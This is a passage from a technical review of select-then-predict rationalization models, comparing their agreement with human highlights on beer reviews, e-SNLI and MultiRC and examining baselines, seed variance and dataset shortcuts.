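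All of these scores come from a single random seed, which Liu and colleagues took from FR's code. They argue that testing so many settings makes up for this. The correction improved the score in all 18 comparisons, which is reasonable evidence that it helps on this data. But with one seed, we can't tell whether RNP's low aroma score at 20% is typical or the result of an unlucky training run.

Scores from different studies suggest that such variation can be large. *You Only Forward Once* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) lists RNP scores from another group's experiments on the less correlated data. At selection rates of 10 to 12%, RNP scored 56.2 for appearance, 57.3 for aroma and 47.5 for palate. The palate score is 11 points below Liu and colleagues' score at a similar length, a larger difference than any gain from the correction.

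The original RNP also looks better than Liu and colleagues' later version. Its precision on appearance was 96.3 with 14% of the text selected, compared with 69.3 with 10% selected for the later version. Lei and colleagues trained the original with REINFORCE to predict exact ratings, using over 70,000 reviews per aspect. Liu and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax and predicted two classes, with about 34,000 reviews for appearance. Any of these differences could affect the score, so a result for "RNP" applies only to the implementation tested.

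Jiang and colleagues report results on the original, correlated reviews for HardKuma, a model by Bastings, Aziz and Titov that stretches and clips a continuous distribution. At rationale lengths of 10, 20 and 30%, it scores 37.4, 67.0 and 55.7 on appearance, 27.3, 44.5 and 34.5 on aroma, and 6.8, 17.7 and 30.2 on palate. The palate score at 10% is below the 11 that random words would score, so at that length the model was selecting text about something else.

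Liu and colleagues also tried a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they fine-tuned on the labels alone. It wrote a label and a rationale for each review and scored 60.2 on appearance, 59.8 on aroma and 50.4 on palate. They didn't control the rationale length, but precision and recall imply that the model selected about 9 to 11% of the text, so the right comparison is with RNP's results at 10%. Llama scored higher than RNP on appearance and lower on aroma and palate. With two examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, it scored 15.7, 20.6 and 16.4, about what random words would score at that length. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current language models.

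### When BERT replaces the recurrent encoder

Several studies found that the pretrained encoder BERT selects worse rationales than a small GRU, even though it usually classifies text better. In Liu and colleagues' BERT results, RNP scores 20.0 on appearance, 27.6 on aroma and 22.8 on palate at a selection rate of about 10%. With GRUs, it had scored 48.8, 63.7 and 58.7. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) lists similarly low appearance scores for two other BERT-based extractors, 20.5 for Sparse IB and 28.6 for SPECTRA.

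The comparison between the BERT and GRU models isn't quite fair, because only the GRU models had a penalty on breaks in the selected text. Liu and colleagues copied RNP's BERT scores from an earlier paper and followed its settings in their own BERT runs, which left out the penalty. Human highlights here are whole sentences, so a penalty that favors unbroken text should raise agreement. The copied appearance scores are also odd. If they came from pooled tokens, a precision of 48.7 and a recall of 11.7 would imply that the model selected only about 4% of tokens. Either the model selected much less than 10%, or the earlier paper averaged its scores differently.

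Jiang and colleagues ran their own BERT versions of RNP and FR and got a different result:

| Results from | Model | GRU: appearance, aroma, palate | BERT: appearance, aroma, palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | RNP | 48.8, 63.7, 58.7 | 20.0, 27.6, 22.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | FR | 50.8, 64.2, 60.2 | 26.4, 34.8, 30.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues | RNP | 56.2, 57.3, 47.5 | 71.2, 64.7, 69.1 |
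| Jiang and colleagues | FR | 63.2, 68.2, 61.8 | 20.4, 19.9, 17.1 |

Jiang and colleagues' BERT models selected slightly more text than the GRU models (12 to 15%, compared with 10 to 13%), but that can't explain differences this large. With BERT, their RNP improved on all three aspects, while FR fell almost to chance. When they set the selection rate close to the share of text that humans marked, RNP scored 82.8, 73.9 and 63.8 with BERT, compared with 72.3, 58.1 and 65.5 with GRU. So BERT can work in RNP, but whether it does seems to depend on training details that these papers don't isolate.

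Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, propose and test an explanation for the low scores. In each of BERT's 12 layers, every token's vector takes in information from the other tokens. After many layers, they argue, the vectors become so similar that the selector can hardly tell relevant tokens from irrelevant ones.

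To measure this, they computed the variance of a text's token vectors in each dimension and added up the variances. The sum would be zero if all tokens had the same vector. On hotel reviews, the sum was much smaller in the last layer than in earlier ones for the base and large versions of the pretrained encoders BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. But the sum also shrinks if all the vectors become shorter, even if the angles between them stay the same, so a drop in the last layer doesn't prove on its own that tokens have become harder to tell apart.

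In a better test, Yuan and colleagues split BERT in two, with the earlier layers selecting and the later ones predicting, and tried every split from one selecting layer to 11. They ran each split with five random seeds on the aroma aspect, at a selection rate of about 20%. F1 was highest with seven selecting layers and fell in both directions. The decline beyond seven fits their explanation, but each layer added to the selector is taken from the predictor, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

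Their full method, PLMR, also discards irrelevant tokens in stages and uses the full text during training to guide the predictor. On the original, correlated reviews at 10%, it scored 56.8 on appearance, 64.0 on aroma and 50.2 on palate, compared with 25.2, 32.0 and 29.7 for RNP with BERT. Without the full-text guidance, PLMR still scored 55.0, 59.5 and 47.1, so most of the improvement came from the other changes.

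Besides giving the selector better vectors, those changes may have let the predictor use unselected text indirectly, which RNP prevents. PLMR's later layers appear to continue from the vectors that the earlier layers produced, and those vectors already contain information from the whole review. Indirect access to unselected text would make accurate predictions easier and might weaken the training pressure on the selector to choose informative text.

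Yuan and colleagues also checked that a larger encoder doesn't in itself lower scores. On aroma, RNP scored 41.8 with a one-layer GRU, 44.9 with a three-layer GRU and 32.0 with BERT. FR scored 50.2, 53.7 and 39.5 with the same encoders.

They also counted failures, meaning reviews where the model predicted the correct label from a nearly useless rationale. A rationale failed if it contained less than 20% of the marked words and at least 30% of it was punctuation, articles, prepositions, pronouns or conjunctions. By this definition, RNP with BERT failed on 47.7% of the aroma test reviews, and Yuan and colleagues report a much lower rate with a GRU. But ordinary English easily exceeds the 30% threshold. In the sentence about the ruby red-amber color, 13 of the 25 tokens belong to those categories. Raising the threshold to 50% lowers the failure rate to 12.4%.

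Similar token vectors are a plausible cause of the low scores, and the experiments with different splits give some support for this. They can't be the whole explanation, because Jiang and colleagues' RNP did well with the same kind of encoder. Another explanation, from Storek and colleagues, is that a powerful selector can learn to exploit quirks of the predictor that mean nothing to a reader.

### Sparse IB and whole sentences

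Sparse IB, the information-bottleneck method by Paranjape and colleagues, scored a token F1 of 53.1 on the beer reviews, averaged over five seeds. Their model that uses the full text scored 38.4. Among their other BERT-based models, the one that penalizes only excess length scored 49.3, the one with no length penalty scored 48.2, and the one that penalizes every selected sentence scored 28.6. On IOU F1 with the 0.1 threshold, Sparse IB scored 52.3 and the full-text model scored 37.8.

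Sparse IB's score of 53.1 is not directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' scores. If the full-text row is the score for highlighting everything, its F1 of 38.4 implies that annotators marked about 24% of the text, well above the 12 to 19% in Liu and colleagues' data. Paranjape and colleagues also give one score for the beer reviews instead of one per aspect, and their model predicts star ratings instead of two classes. The fairest comparison is between each model's score and the score for highlighting everything. Sparse IB scores about 1.4 times that baseline, while Liu and colleagues' RNP scores 2.3 times the baseline on appearance at 20%.

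This modest result is more surprising because Sparse IB had two advantages. It selects whole sentences, the same unit that the annotators labeled, and Paranjape and colleagues chose its settings by its overlap with human highlights. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* lists a far lower score, 20.5, for the same method. That score comes from another group's experiments, and the gap is one more sign that results with BERT depend heavily on the setup.

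### Higher scores from models that read everything

The highest scores on the less correlated reviews come from models without a separate selector and predictor. Jiang and colleagues' YOFO (You Only Forward Once) is a single BERT that reads the full review and drops tokens as the text passes through its layers. The tokens that remain are the rationale. A special token, which the model never drops, collects information for the prediction. A year later, *MARE* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) extended this design to predict all three aspects with one model.

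With selection rates close to the marked share, the average F1 over the three aspects is:

| Model | Average F1 | Prediction uses only the selected text |
|---|---|---|
| RNP | 65.6 | yes |
| FR | 74.4 | yes |
| DR | 76.4 | yes |
| YOFO | 86.5 | no |
| MARE | 88.8 | no |

DR is a variant of RNP in which the selector and the predictor learn at different speeds. The extractors select nearly the same share of the text as humans marked, so the highest possible scores are all 96 or above, and selection length hardly affects the comparison. MARE scored 92.5 on appearance, 92.0 on aroma and 82.0 on palate. The standard deviations over three random seeds were 0.4, 0.3 and 1.3 points, so MARE's lead over RNP isn't due to chance.

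YOFO and MARE solve an easier problem, however. MARE starts dropping tokens only at the ninth of BERT's 12 layers. By then, the remaining vectors and the special tokens contain information from the whole review, so its predictions can depend on text it didn't select. The exclusion guarantee that motivated RNP doesn't hold for either model. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in the YOFO paper and argue that a rationale should support a prediction but needn't be its only basis.

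MARE also learns from more labels than RNP. It trains on the ratings for appearance, aroma and palate in turn, with a special token for each aspect, so it can learn what distinguishes them. An RNP model for appearance never receives an aroma rating. But these extra labels can't account for most of the improvement, because YOFO trains on one aspect at a time and scores only 2.3 points lower on average.

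MARE's results depend on how it removes tokens. In an earlier version of the deletion step, information from dropped tokens could still reach the remaining tokens. When Jiang and colleagues used that version in MARE, F1 fell to 69.4 on appearance, 68.6 on aroma and 3.9 on palate. They attribute the drop to information leaking between aspects. YOFO uses the same earlier version and scores 79.2 on palate, but it handles only one aspect at a time.

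A model trained only on ratings can learn to find the sentences that people labeled, with over 90% agreement on appearance and aroma. RNP's lower scores therefore can't be due mainly to inconsistent annotations or to ratings that contain too little information. Something about predicting from the selection alone, or about training two networks together, makes the task harder.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether YOFO's rationales contain enough information to predict the label. They trained a new BERT classifier only on the text YOFO had selected for appearance. This classifier was right on 86.8% of the development reviews, compared with 90.1% for a classifier trained on full reviews and 75.9% for always choosing the more common label. The selected text therefore contains most of the information needed to predict the appearance rating, although YOFO could also use the rest of the review.

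## Sentence pairs in e-SNLI

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human highlights and written explanations to SNLI, an existing collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open (the neutral label). The highlights mark evidence for the label, often in both sentences, whereas those in the beer reviews mark a topic.

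One contradiction in e-SNLI has the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The written explanation is that holding a stick means using one's hands. The highlights that fit this explanation are "holds a stick" and "empty-handed", four of the pair's 14 words.

### The highlighting rules

Annotators knew the correct label. They first highlighted the words they considered essential for it, then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of those words. The rules for highlighting depended on the label:

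| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | at least one word | optional |
| Contradiction | at least one word | at least one word |
| Neutral | not allowed | at least one word |

According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), these restrictions put annotators in the right frame of mind and helped filter out incorrect explanations. Camburu and colleagues also asked annotators to focus on the non-obvious elements rather than words the hypothesis repeats from the premise. For neutral and contradictory pairs, they accepted explanations that gave only one of several reasons, so an extractor that selects a different, equally good reason loses points.

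The rule for neutral pairs is the hardest for an extractor to match. In another example, a dark-haired woman stands behind a child in a swing, and the hypothesis describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The explanation is that "child" doesn't imply "daughter" and "woman" doesn't imply "mother". Each comparison needs a premise word, but of these four words, annotators could highlight only "mother" and "daughter". If they marked only those two, an extractor that selected all four would have a precision of 50% and a token F1 of 0.67.

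An extractor that matched the highlights perfectly would give its predictor only "mother" and "daughter", but the same two words could come from a pair whose premise also mentions a mother and her daughter, where the right label might be entailment. The predictor could still predict "neutral" if it had learned that a selection without premise words always means neutral. In that case, the selector would have computed the label, and the two words would add little.

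### Training with and without highlights

DeYoung and colleagues trained their BERT-based RNP on e-SNLI both with and without human highlights. They also tested BERT-to-BERT, a pipeline that trains its selector with only the highlights as supervision and its predictor separately on the highlighted text. IOU F1 uses a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Trained on highlights | Label F1 | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
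|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | no | 0.903 | 0.261 | 0.379 |
| RNP | yes | 0.917 | 0.693 | 0.692 |
| BERT-to-BERT | yes | 0.733 | 0.704 | 0.701 |

Adding highlights raised RNP's token F1 by 83% and its IOU F1 by more than 150%, but its label F1 by only 0.014. With highlights, the model came fairly close to individual annotators, who average a token F1 of 0.799 against the majority vote. Very different selections thus allow nearly the same label predictions, so a training loss based on labels does little to steer the selector toward the words people would highlight.

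High agreement doesn't ensure good predictions either. BERT-to-BERT's selections match the highlights about as well as the supervised RNP's, but its label F1 is 0.184 lower. One likely reason is that its predictor learned from human highlights and then received a selector's imperfect predictions of them, while RNP's selector and predictor learned together.

### Comparison with highlighting everything

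ERASER's appendix gives a marked share of 27.3% for the training pairs and 25.6% for the validation pairs, but none for the test pairs. With these shares, highlighting every word would score a token F1 of about 0.43 and 0.41 respectively. The unsupervised RNP scored 0.379, below both. The formula slightly overestimates the mean F1 over pairs, so the true difference may be very small, but on these figures the model did no better than highlighting every word.

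*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) reports that annotators highlighted a much lower share of the words in e-SNLI, about 18%. At that share, highlighting every word would score only 0.31, which is below RNP's score.

The two figures may differ because one leaves out the neutral premises, which contain no highlights. DeYoung and colleagues define their figure as a share of each "relevant document", which could exclude these premises. They also report an average of 1.7 sentences per pair, which is consistent with counting both sentences for entailment and contradiction pairs but only the hypothesis for neutral pairs. However, they caution that sentence counts mean little for this dataset. The right baseline for RNP is about 0.41 if its input also left out the neutral premises, and about 0.31 if it read every pair in full.

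IOU F1 gives clearer evidence that the selector learned something. Selecting the whole text would score close to 0, and selecting random words would also score poorly. The validation pairs have about 2.4 human spans each, averaging 1.6 tokens, so an isolated word usually counts as a match only if humans highlighted that word alone. Based on these counts, random selection would score roughly 0.13 or less. RNP scored 0.261, about twice that.

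DeYoung and colleagues don't report the model's precision and recall or how much text it selected, so the low token F1 could come from selecting too many words, too few or the wrong ones.

### Word scores from ordinary classifiers

DeYoung and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on the labels and used three methods to score the importance of each word. Unlike a select-then-predict model, this classifier reads all the text it receives, and the words are scored afterwards. Its attention weights have an AUPRC of 0.395 against the human highlights, compared with 0.357 for random scores. Gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in a word's vector affects the prediction, reach 0.416. LIME, which repeatedly deletes words from the input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction, reaches 0.513.

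These numbers show that a classifier can become sensitive to some of the words people mark without training on highlights, though they can't be compared with RNP's token F1. The scoring method matters a lot. Deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.437 on average, compared with 0.180 for gradients and 0.105 for attention. LIME has an advantage in this test because it works by deleting words. Still, LIME best identified the words the classifier depended on and also agreed best with people.

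Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, scored premises and hypotheses separately, using a recurrent classifier with about 81% label accuracy. The table shows token F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Its first row is calculated from the paper's shares of marked tokens, 18.5% for premises and 35.2% for hypotheses.

| Method | Premise | Hypothesis |
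|---|---|---|
| Highlighting everything | 31.2 | 52.1 |
| Attention above a threshold | 19.6 | 39.9 |
| Attention with extra training terms | 22.2 | 57.8 |
| Anchors | 27.1 | 58.0 |
| LIME | 53.7 | 61.6 |
| Tagger trained on highlights | 55.7 | 65.4 |

Anchors looks for a set of words that keeps the prediction the same when other words change. The extra training terms push attention toward a few words, and one of them encodes the rule that premises in neutral pairs have no highlights.

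Attention selected premise words with a precision of 20.0%, barely above the 18.5% expected by chance. LIME's precision on premises was 60.6% for the same kind of classifier, so the classifier's predictions did depend on premise words that people had highlighted, even though its attention weights didn't identify them. LIME came within four points of the tagger trained on highlights in both sentences. The human highlights had some influence on these results, because Thorne and colleagues chose among models partly by hypothesis F1 on development data.

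### Later models

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, tested two newer select-then-predict models on e-SNLI. FRESH first scores the words with an ordinary classifier and then trains a separate predictor on the highest-scoring ones. A2R trains a selector and predictor together, with help from a second predictor that uses attention over the full text. Their own method, UNIREX, predicts from the full text and trains the classifier so that the selected words are enough for the prediction and removing them makes the prediction worse. All the models use the BigBird encoder, and the scores are averages over three seeds.

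| Model | Trained on highlights | AUPRC | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH | no | 38.8 | 72.9 |
| FRESH | yes | 87.9 | 73.4 |
| A2R | no | 48.5 | 52.7 |
| UNIREX, gradient-based scores | no | 45.3 | 90.3 |
| UNIREX, separate learned extractor | yes | 87.0 | 90.5 |

The pattern is the same as in ERASER. Training on highlights more than doubled FRESH's AUPRC but hardly changed its average label F1, although F1 scores varied widely between seeds. Even the models trained without highlights are not fully independent of them, because Chan and colleagues tuned every method on a combined score that includes agreement with highlights on development data.

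Their token F1 should be read differently from ERASER's because it appears to average the F1 for marked words with the F1 for unmarked words. One gradient method scores 15.27 with every seed. On such a scale, selecting every word would give that score if people marked 18% of the text. Selecting nothing would then score 45, and randomly selecting as many words as people marked would score 50. FRESH's 53.7 without highlights is therefore only slightly better than chance.

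A2R's token F1 of 29.5 has a standard deviation of 24.7. Two runs at 15.27 and one at 58.08 would produce these figures. If that is what happened, every word passed the cutoff in the two lower-scoring runs, and no run scored near the average.

Chan and colleagues' ordinary classifier has a label F1 of 90.8, compared with 96.0 for DeYoung and colleagues' classifier. The gap could be because ERASER's models received neutral pairs without their premises, since a missing premise would reveal the label. Differences in encoders and training could also contribute.

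In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) report that their best setting beats earlier methods on e-SNLI by 11%, measured by a score that combines faithfulness, agreement and label performance. The combined score doesn't show how much agreement improved. Their classifier also trains on the full text, so this isn't a result for strict select-then-predict models.

*SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) selects links between premise words and hypothesis words instead of highlights. In one version, the predictor has the whole hypothesis but receives information about the premise only through these links. Its label F1 on SNLI is 0.85, or 0.82 with at most four links. So a few links are enough for fairly good predictions, although each linked word's vector can also contain information from neighboring words. Guerreiro and Martins didn't measure how closely the links agree with e-SNLI highlights.

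### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

A model can often guess the label without the premise. Crowd workers created SNLI by reading photo captions and writing one hypothesis for each label, and their writing habits left clues to the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. A BERT model in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reached 72%.

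Words such as "outdoors" and "animal" suggest entailment, "sad" and "favorite" suggest neutral, and "nobody" and "sleeping" suggest contradiction. The instructions to the crowd workers may have encouraged this, since they included a sample entailment for a caption about two dogs in a field, which was that there are animals outdoors. Some patterns nearly determine the label. *HypoNLI* (2020) reports that hypotheses containing "dog" and later "sleeping" have the same label 97.5% of the time. But individual clues are rare, and none of the five words most typical of contradictions appears in more than 3.2% of them.

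A selector could exploit these clues by choosing "sleeping" and ignoring the premise, whereas a person would also mark "running" in the premise. Some evidence suggests that the clues and the highlights differ. Thorne and colleagues found that their tagger often chose common words such as "man" and "dog", which people frequently highlight, and that most of these words aren't on the published lists of clues. Camburu and colleagues trained one model to predict labels from hypotheses alone and another to write explanations from them. On the same 100 test pairs, the first model predicted 66 labels correctly, while the second wrote only about 7 correct explanations. But writing an explanation is harder than selecting words, so this result doesn't measure how well the clues match the highlights.

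Hypothesis clues alone can't explain RNP's results. A model that ignored the premise would be right about 70% of the time, while RNP's label F1 is 0.903. At least the selector must have used the premises, if it received them all. But it might have inferred the label first and then passed mostly hypothesis words to the predictor.

A rationale with no premise words could still agree fairly well with human highlights. If premises are twice as long as hypotheses, about half of the highlighted words are in the hypothesis, based on Thorne and colleagues' figures for the share of words highlighted in each. A selector that chose exactly those hypothesis words would have perfect precision, a recall of about 49% and a token F1 of about 0.66. RNP scored 0.379, so it must also have missed many of the highlighted hypothesis words or selected many unhighlighted words.

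Other shortcuts involve both sentences, and a hypothesis-only test can miss them. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with a version of SNLI that replaces each premise with the correct label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this version, although the full task is trivial.

Word overlap is a more realistic example. Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailment pairs but only 0.2% of other pairs. A selector that uses overlap would choose words that appear in both sentences, which Camburu and colleagues asked annotators not to focus on.

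Guerreiro and Martins found that a model they trained on MultiNLI, a related dataset, relied strongly on word overlap. They tested it on HANS, a set of pairs in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. Its accuracy was above 99% when the correct answer was entailment and below 2% when it wasn't. After they added similar examples to the training data, accuracy rose above 99% on both kinds of pairs, but the links the model selected looked much the same. The model had changed how it used the selected words, which a comparison with human highlights would not detect.

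Gururangan and colleagues' split of the SNLI test set allows a more direct test of the hypothesis clues. They label pairs "Easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got them right and "Hard" otherwise. Three models that read both sentences were right on 92 to 93% of the Easy pairs but only 69 to 73% of the Hard ones. If hypothesis clues were the main cause of RNP's low agreement, its token F1 should be lower on the Easy pairs, with most of the missed highlights in the premise. DeYoung and colleagues report only one score for the whole test set.

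## Reading-comprehension passages in MultiRC

MultiRC is a set of short passages from many genres, with questions whose answers depend on more than one sentence. In the ERASER version, a model receives a passage, a question and one candidate answer, and has to judge the answer true or false. For a passage explaining lightning, the question is what we are seeing when we see lightning, and the candidate answer, "the discharge of electrons", is true. The evidence is "Eventually the electrons are discharged" and "This is what we see as lightning". Both sentences are needed because the first doesn't mention lightning and "this" in the second refers back to the first.

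### Evidence for the question

ERASER's version of MultiRC contains 32,091 combinations of passage, question and answer, but only 539 passages, which average 15 sentences each. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) report in *Why do you think that?* that about 72% of the combinations in the training set have two evidence sentences, 21% have three and 6% have four or more. Human highlights cover roughly 16% of the sentences and 17 to 18% of the tokens.

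Each set of highlights is for a question, so all of that question's candidate answers have the same evidence. If another candidate for the lightning question were "falling rain", its evidence would also be the two sentences about electrons. A person can reject "falling rain" by comparing it with the right answer in those sentences, but a model might reject it only because the passage never mentions rain.

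In MultiRC, the true and false answers to a question share the same highlighted evidence. A selector that matched the highlights perfectly would therefore select the same text for both, and no one could tell from the selection alone which answers were true. This is an advantage for researchers over e-SNLI, where a selection without premise words can be enough to reveal that a pair is neutral.

With these shares of the text marked, highlighting the whole passage would give an F1 of about 0.30 over tokens, or 0.27 over sentences. Highlighting a random quarter of the passage would give a token F1 of about 0.21. When members of DeYoung and colleagues' team annotated 99 passages themselves, their highlights averaged a token F1 of 0.749 against the existing ones.

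### The collapse of RNP in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues trained RNP on MultiRC using labels alone. It reached a label F1 of 0.648 but scored 0.000 on both token F1 and IOU F1. They attribute the zero scores to REINFORCE, the noisy sampling method that the original RNP used. Selecting even five random words per passage would give a token F1 of about 0.03, so the selector most likely selected nothing.

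A model with an empty rationale can still predict fairly well if its predictor receives the question and the answer, as it does in later MultiRC models. The collapsed model's label F1 was 0.648, compared with 0.363 for always choosing the more common label, so its predictor had learned something about which answers tend to be true. The passage may have mattered little even to models that received it, since an ordinary classifier that DeYoung and colleagues trained on the full text scored only 0.655.

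Adding human highlights to RNP's training raised its token F1 from zero to 0.456 and its IOU F1 to 0.271. Its label F1 rose to just 0.655.

The ordinary classifier's attention weights have an AUPRC of 0.244 against the human highlights, compared with 0.224 for its gradients, 0.208 for its LIME scores and 0.186 for random scores. LIME agreed best with the human highlights on e-SNLI, but on MultiRC it is the closest of the three to chance. Deleting the words LIME ranked highest still lowered the predicted probability the most, by 0.213, compared with 0.077 for gradients and 0.036 for attention. The words this classifier depended on most were therefore only slightly more likely than random words to be part of the human evidence.

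### Sparse IB and the whole passage

Sparse IB, the information-bottleneck method that selects whole sentences, doesn't use REINFORCE and doesn't collapse. Paranjape and colleagues report that it reaches a token F1 of 24.9 and an IOU F1 of 24.3 at the 0.1 threshold, on a scale from 0 to 100. They list higher scores, 29.1 and 29.2, for their full-text model, which they describe as predicting no rationale. They don't explain how they computed that model's agreement with the highlights.

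The scores are consistent with a model that highlights the whole passage. Such a model would have a token F1 of 2h/(1 + h), where h is the share of tokens that humans marked. A token F1 of 29.1 therefore implies that humans marked 17.0% of tokens, close to ERASER's figures of 17.4% for the training passages and 18.5% for the validation passages. The same check works for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in ERASER, where the full-text row's token F1 of 33.7 implies a share of 20.3%, compared with ERASER's figures of 20.0% and 21.6%.

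The IOU F1 also fits, provided that each sentence counts as a separate span. Every highlighted sentence then has an exact match, and the IOU F1 comes out close to the token F1. A single span covering the whole passage would rarely match anything, because an average evidence sentence makes up only 7% of the text and the threshold is 10%. Another clue is in the appendix, where Paranjape and colleagues describe two models that selected 96% and 98% of the sentences in FEVER development data. Both had an IOU F1 of 36.2, the same as the full-text row for FEVER.

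Sparse IB agrees with human highlights less than a method that highlights every sentence. The gap comes from Sparse IB's lower recall, although Paranjape and colleagues attribute it to low precision. At a selection rate of 25%, Sparse IB's token F1 implies a precision of roughly 21% and a recall of 31%. Highlighting every sentence has a recall of 100% but a precision of only about 17%. Selecting 25% of sentences at random would have the same 17% precision, a recall of 25% and an F1 of about 20.

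Selecting the best possible quarter of the passage would give a token F1 of about 81, so the length of the selection doesn't explain the low score either. The three baselines keep the same share of sentences at test time and have token F1 scores of 19.9, 20.8 and 21.7. These scores are no better than chance, and Sparse IB's is only a little better.

### Later models trained on labels alone

*What to Learn, and How* tests a version of RNP that uses Gumbel-softmax instead of REINFORCE. Its predictor first trains on full passages, which seems to make a collapse less likely. The model has a label accuracy of 67.2% and a token F1 of 22.2. Its precision is 18.5%, about the same as the share of tokens that humans marked as evidence, so its selections are hardly better than random.

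*What to Learn, and How* includes an example passage in which Susan, who has five friends, calls all of them to invite them to a birthday party. The question is how many people Susan called, and the candidate answer is 5. The rationale left out the number of friends, and the model labeled the answer false. When the same model received only the human highlights, it labeled the answer true.

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, trained Sparse IB with separate BERT encoders for the selector and the predictor. Its sentence-level F1 was 15.8, below the 18 that a random fifth of the sentences would score. Storek and colleagues tested a BERT version of A2R, which selected a fifth of the sentences and averaged 19.3 over five seeds. Replacing some uninformative words in the rationale with random words during training raised this to 23.8. Yeo, Satapathy and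 Cambria (2024), in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, reran Sparse IB with RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, and got 23.1.

The table compares these models with versions that also learned from highlights. Agreement is F1 over tokens in the first three rows and over sentences in the others. The label scores are F1 in the first two rows and accuracy in the others.

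| Model | Agreement, labels only | Agreement, with highlights | Label score, labels only | Label score, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP with REINFORCE (DeYoung and colleagues) | 0.0 | 45.6 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Sparse IB (Paranjape and colleagues) | 24.9 | 54.0 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| RNP with Gumbel-softmax (*What to Learn, and How*) | 22.2 | 46.5 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| Sparse IB, separate encoders (Chen and colleagues) | 15.8 | 36.1 | 65.4 | 68.7 |
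| A2R with BERT (Storek and colleagues) | 19.3 | – | 66.1 | – |
| The same with random words (Storek and colleagues) | 23.8 | – | 66.4 | – |
| Sparse IB with RoBERTa (Yeo and colleagues) | 23.1 | 52.7 | 64.1 | 67.6 |

For the Sparse IB models of Paranjape and colleagues and of Yeo and colleagues, "with highlights" means that a quarter of the training examples had highlights. Yeo and colleagues also raised agreement to 56.4 using highlights for only a tenth of the examples, compared with 64.1 for their fully supervised model. They used those highlights to train a separate model to judge whether a sentence supports an answer, then trained the selector on its judgments.

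No label-only model in the table does better than highlighting the whole passage. Where a comparison is possible, training on human highlights raised agreement by 20 to 46 points but changed the label score by only −0.2 to 4.3 points. Other kinds of models may behave differently. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports a strong correlation between label accuracy and agreement with human highlights in few-shot learning, where a model learns from only a handful of examples.

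### Human evidence improves predictions

Models predicted the label better from the human-highlighted sentences alone than from the full passage. When Paranjape and colleagues trained and tested a model on only those sentences, its label F1 was 76.6, compared with 66.8 for the full-text model. *What to Learn, and How* reports a similar result for a BERT classifier trained only on full passages, which was right 68% of the time on full passages and 74% on the highlighted text alone. A selector that found the human evidence would therefore make the predictor's task easier and should lower the training loss.

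Training may fail to lead extractors to the human-highlighted evidence partly because finding a small part of it hardly improves predictions. In *What to Learn, and How*, a classifier given only the highlighted tokens stayed more accurate than on full passages until about 40% of those tokens were randomly deleted. Adding the same number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm. A selector may therefore have to find more than half of the evidence before predictions improve, so it may get little reward for finding slightly more. The model trained only on labels recovered 28% of the highlighted text. The model trained on highlights recovered 53%, but its label accuracy was no higher.

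### A model that judges one sentence at a time

Glockner and colleagues split the passage into sentences instead of sampling masks, and pair each sentence with the question and the answer. They also add one option with no sentence, since the question and answer may be enough. BERT then classifies each option separately, producing one score for "true" and one for "false".

The higher of the two scores serves as the option's confidence, cᵢ. A softmax turns the confidences into weights that sum to one, and the training loss is a weighted sum:

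wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy of the prediction from option i alone, and τ is a temperature that controls how strongly the weights favor the option with the highest confidence. At test time, the model uses that option as the rationale and its prediction as the answer.

Suppose there are two options and τ is 1. The first option scores 3 for "true" and 0 for "false", and the second scores 0 for "true" and 1 for "false". The weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the answer is true, the losses are 0.05 and 1.31, and the weighted sum is 0.20. If the answer is false, the losses are 3.05 and 0.31, and the weighted sum is 2.72. Training can reduce this loss by changing the first option's prediction or by lowering its confidence. Without the softmax, the model could lower the loss indefinitely by making every confidence more negative, even if its predictions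 did not improve.

A single network both selects and predicts, and all its steps have ordinary gradients. But it processes each sentence separately, so it can't resolve what "this" refers to in "This is what we see as lightning".

Glockner and colleagues also built a version that can select two sentences. The table shows averages and standard deviations over three seeds, with IOU F1 at the 0.5 threshold.

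| Model | Label F1 | Token F1 | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on the full passage | 67.3 ± 1.3 | – | – |
| One sentence, labels only | 65.2 ± 3.5 | 20.9 ± 14.8 | 21.4 ± 15.1 |
| Up to two sentences, labels only | 66.7 ± 2.7 | 27.7 ± 6.7 | 27.5 ± 6.9 |
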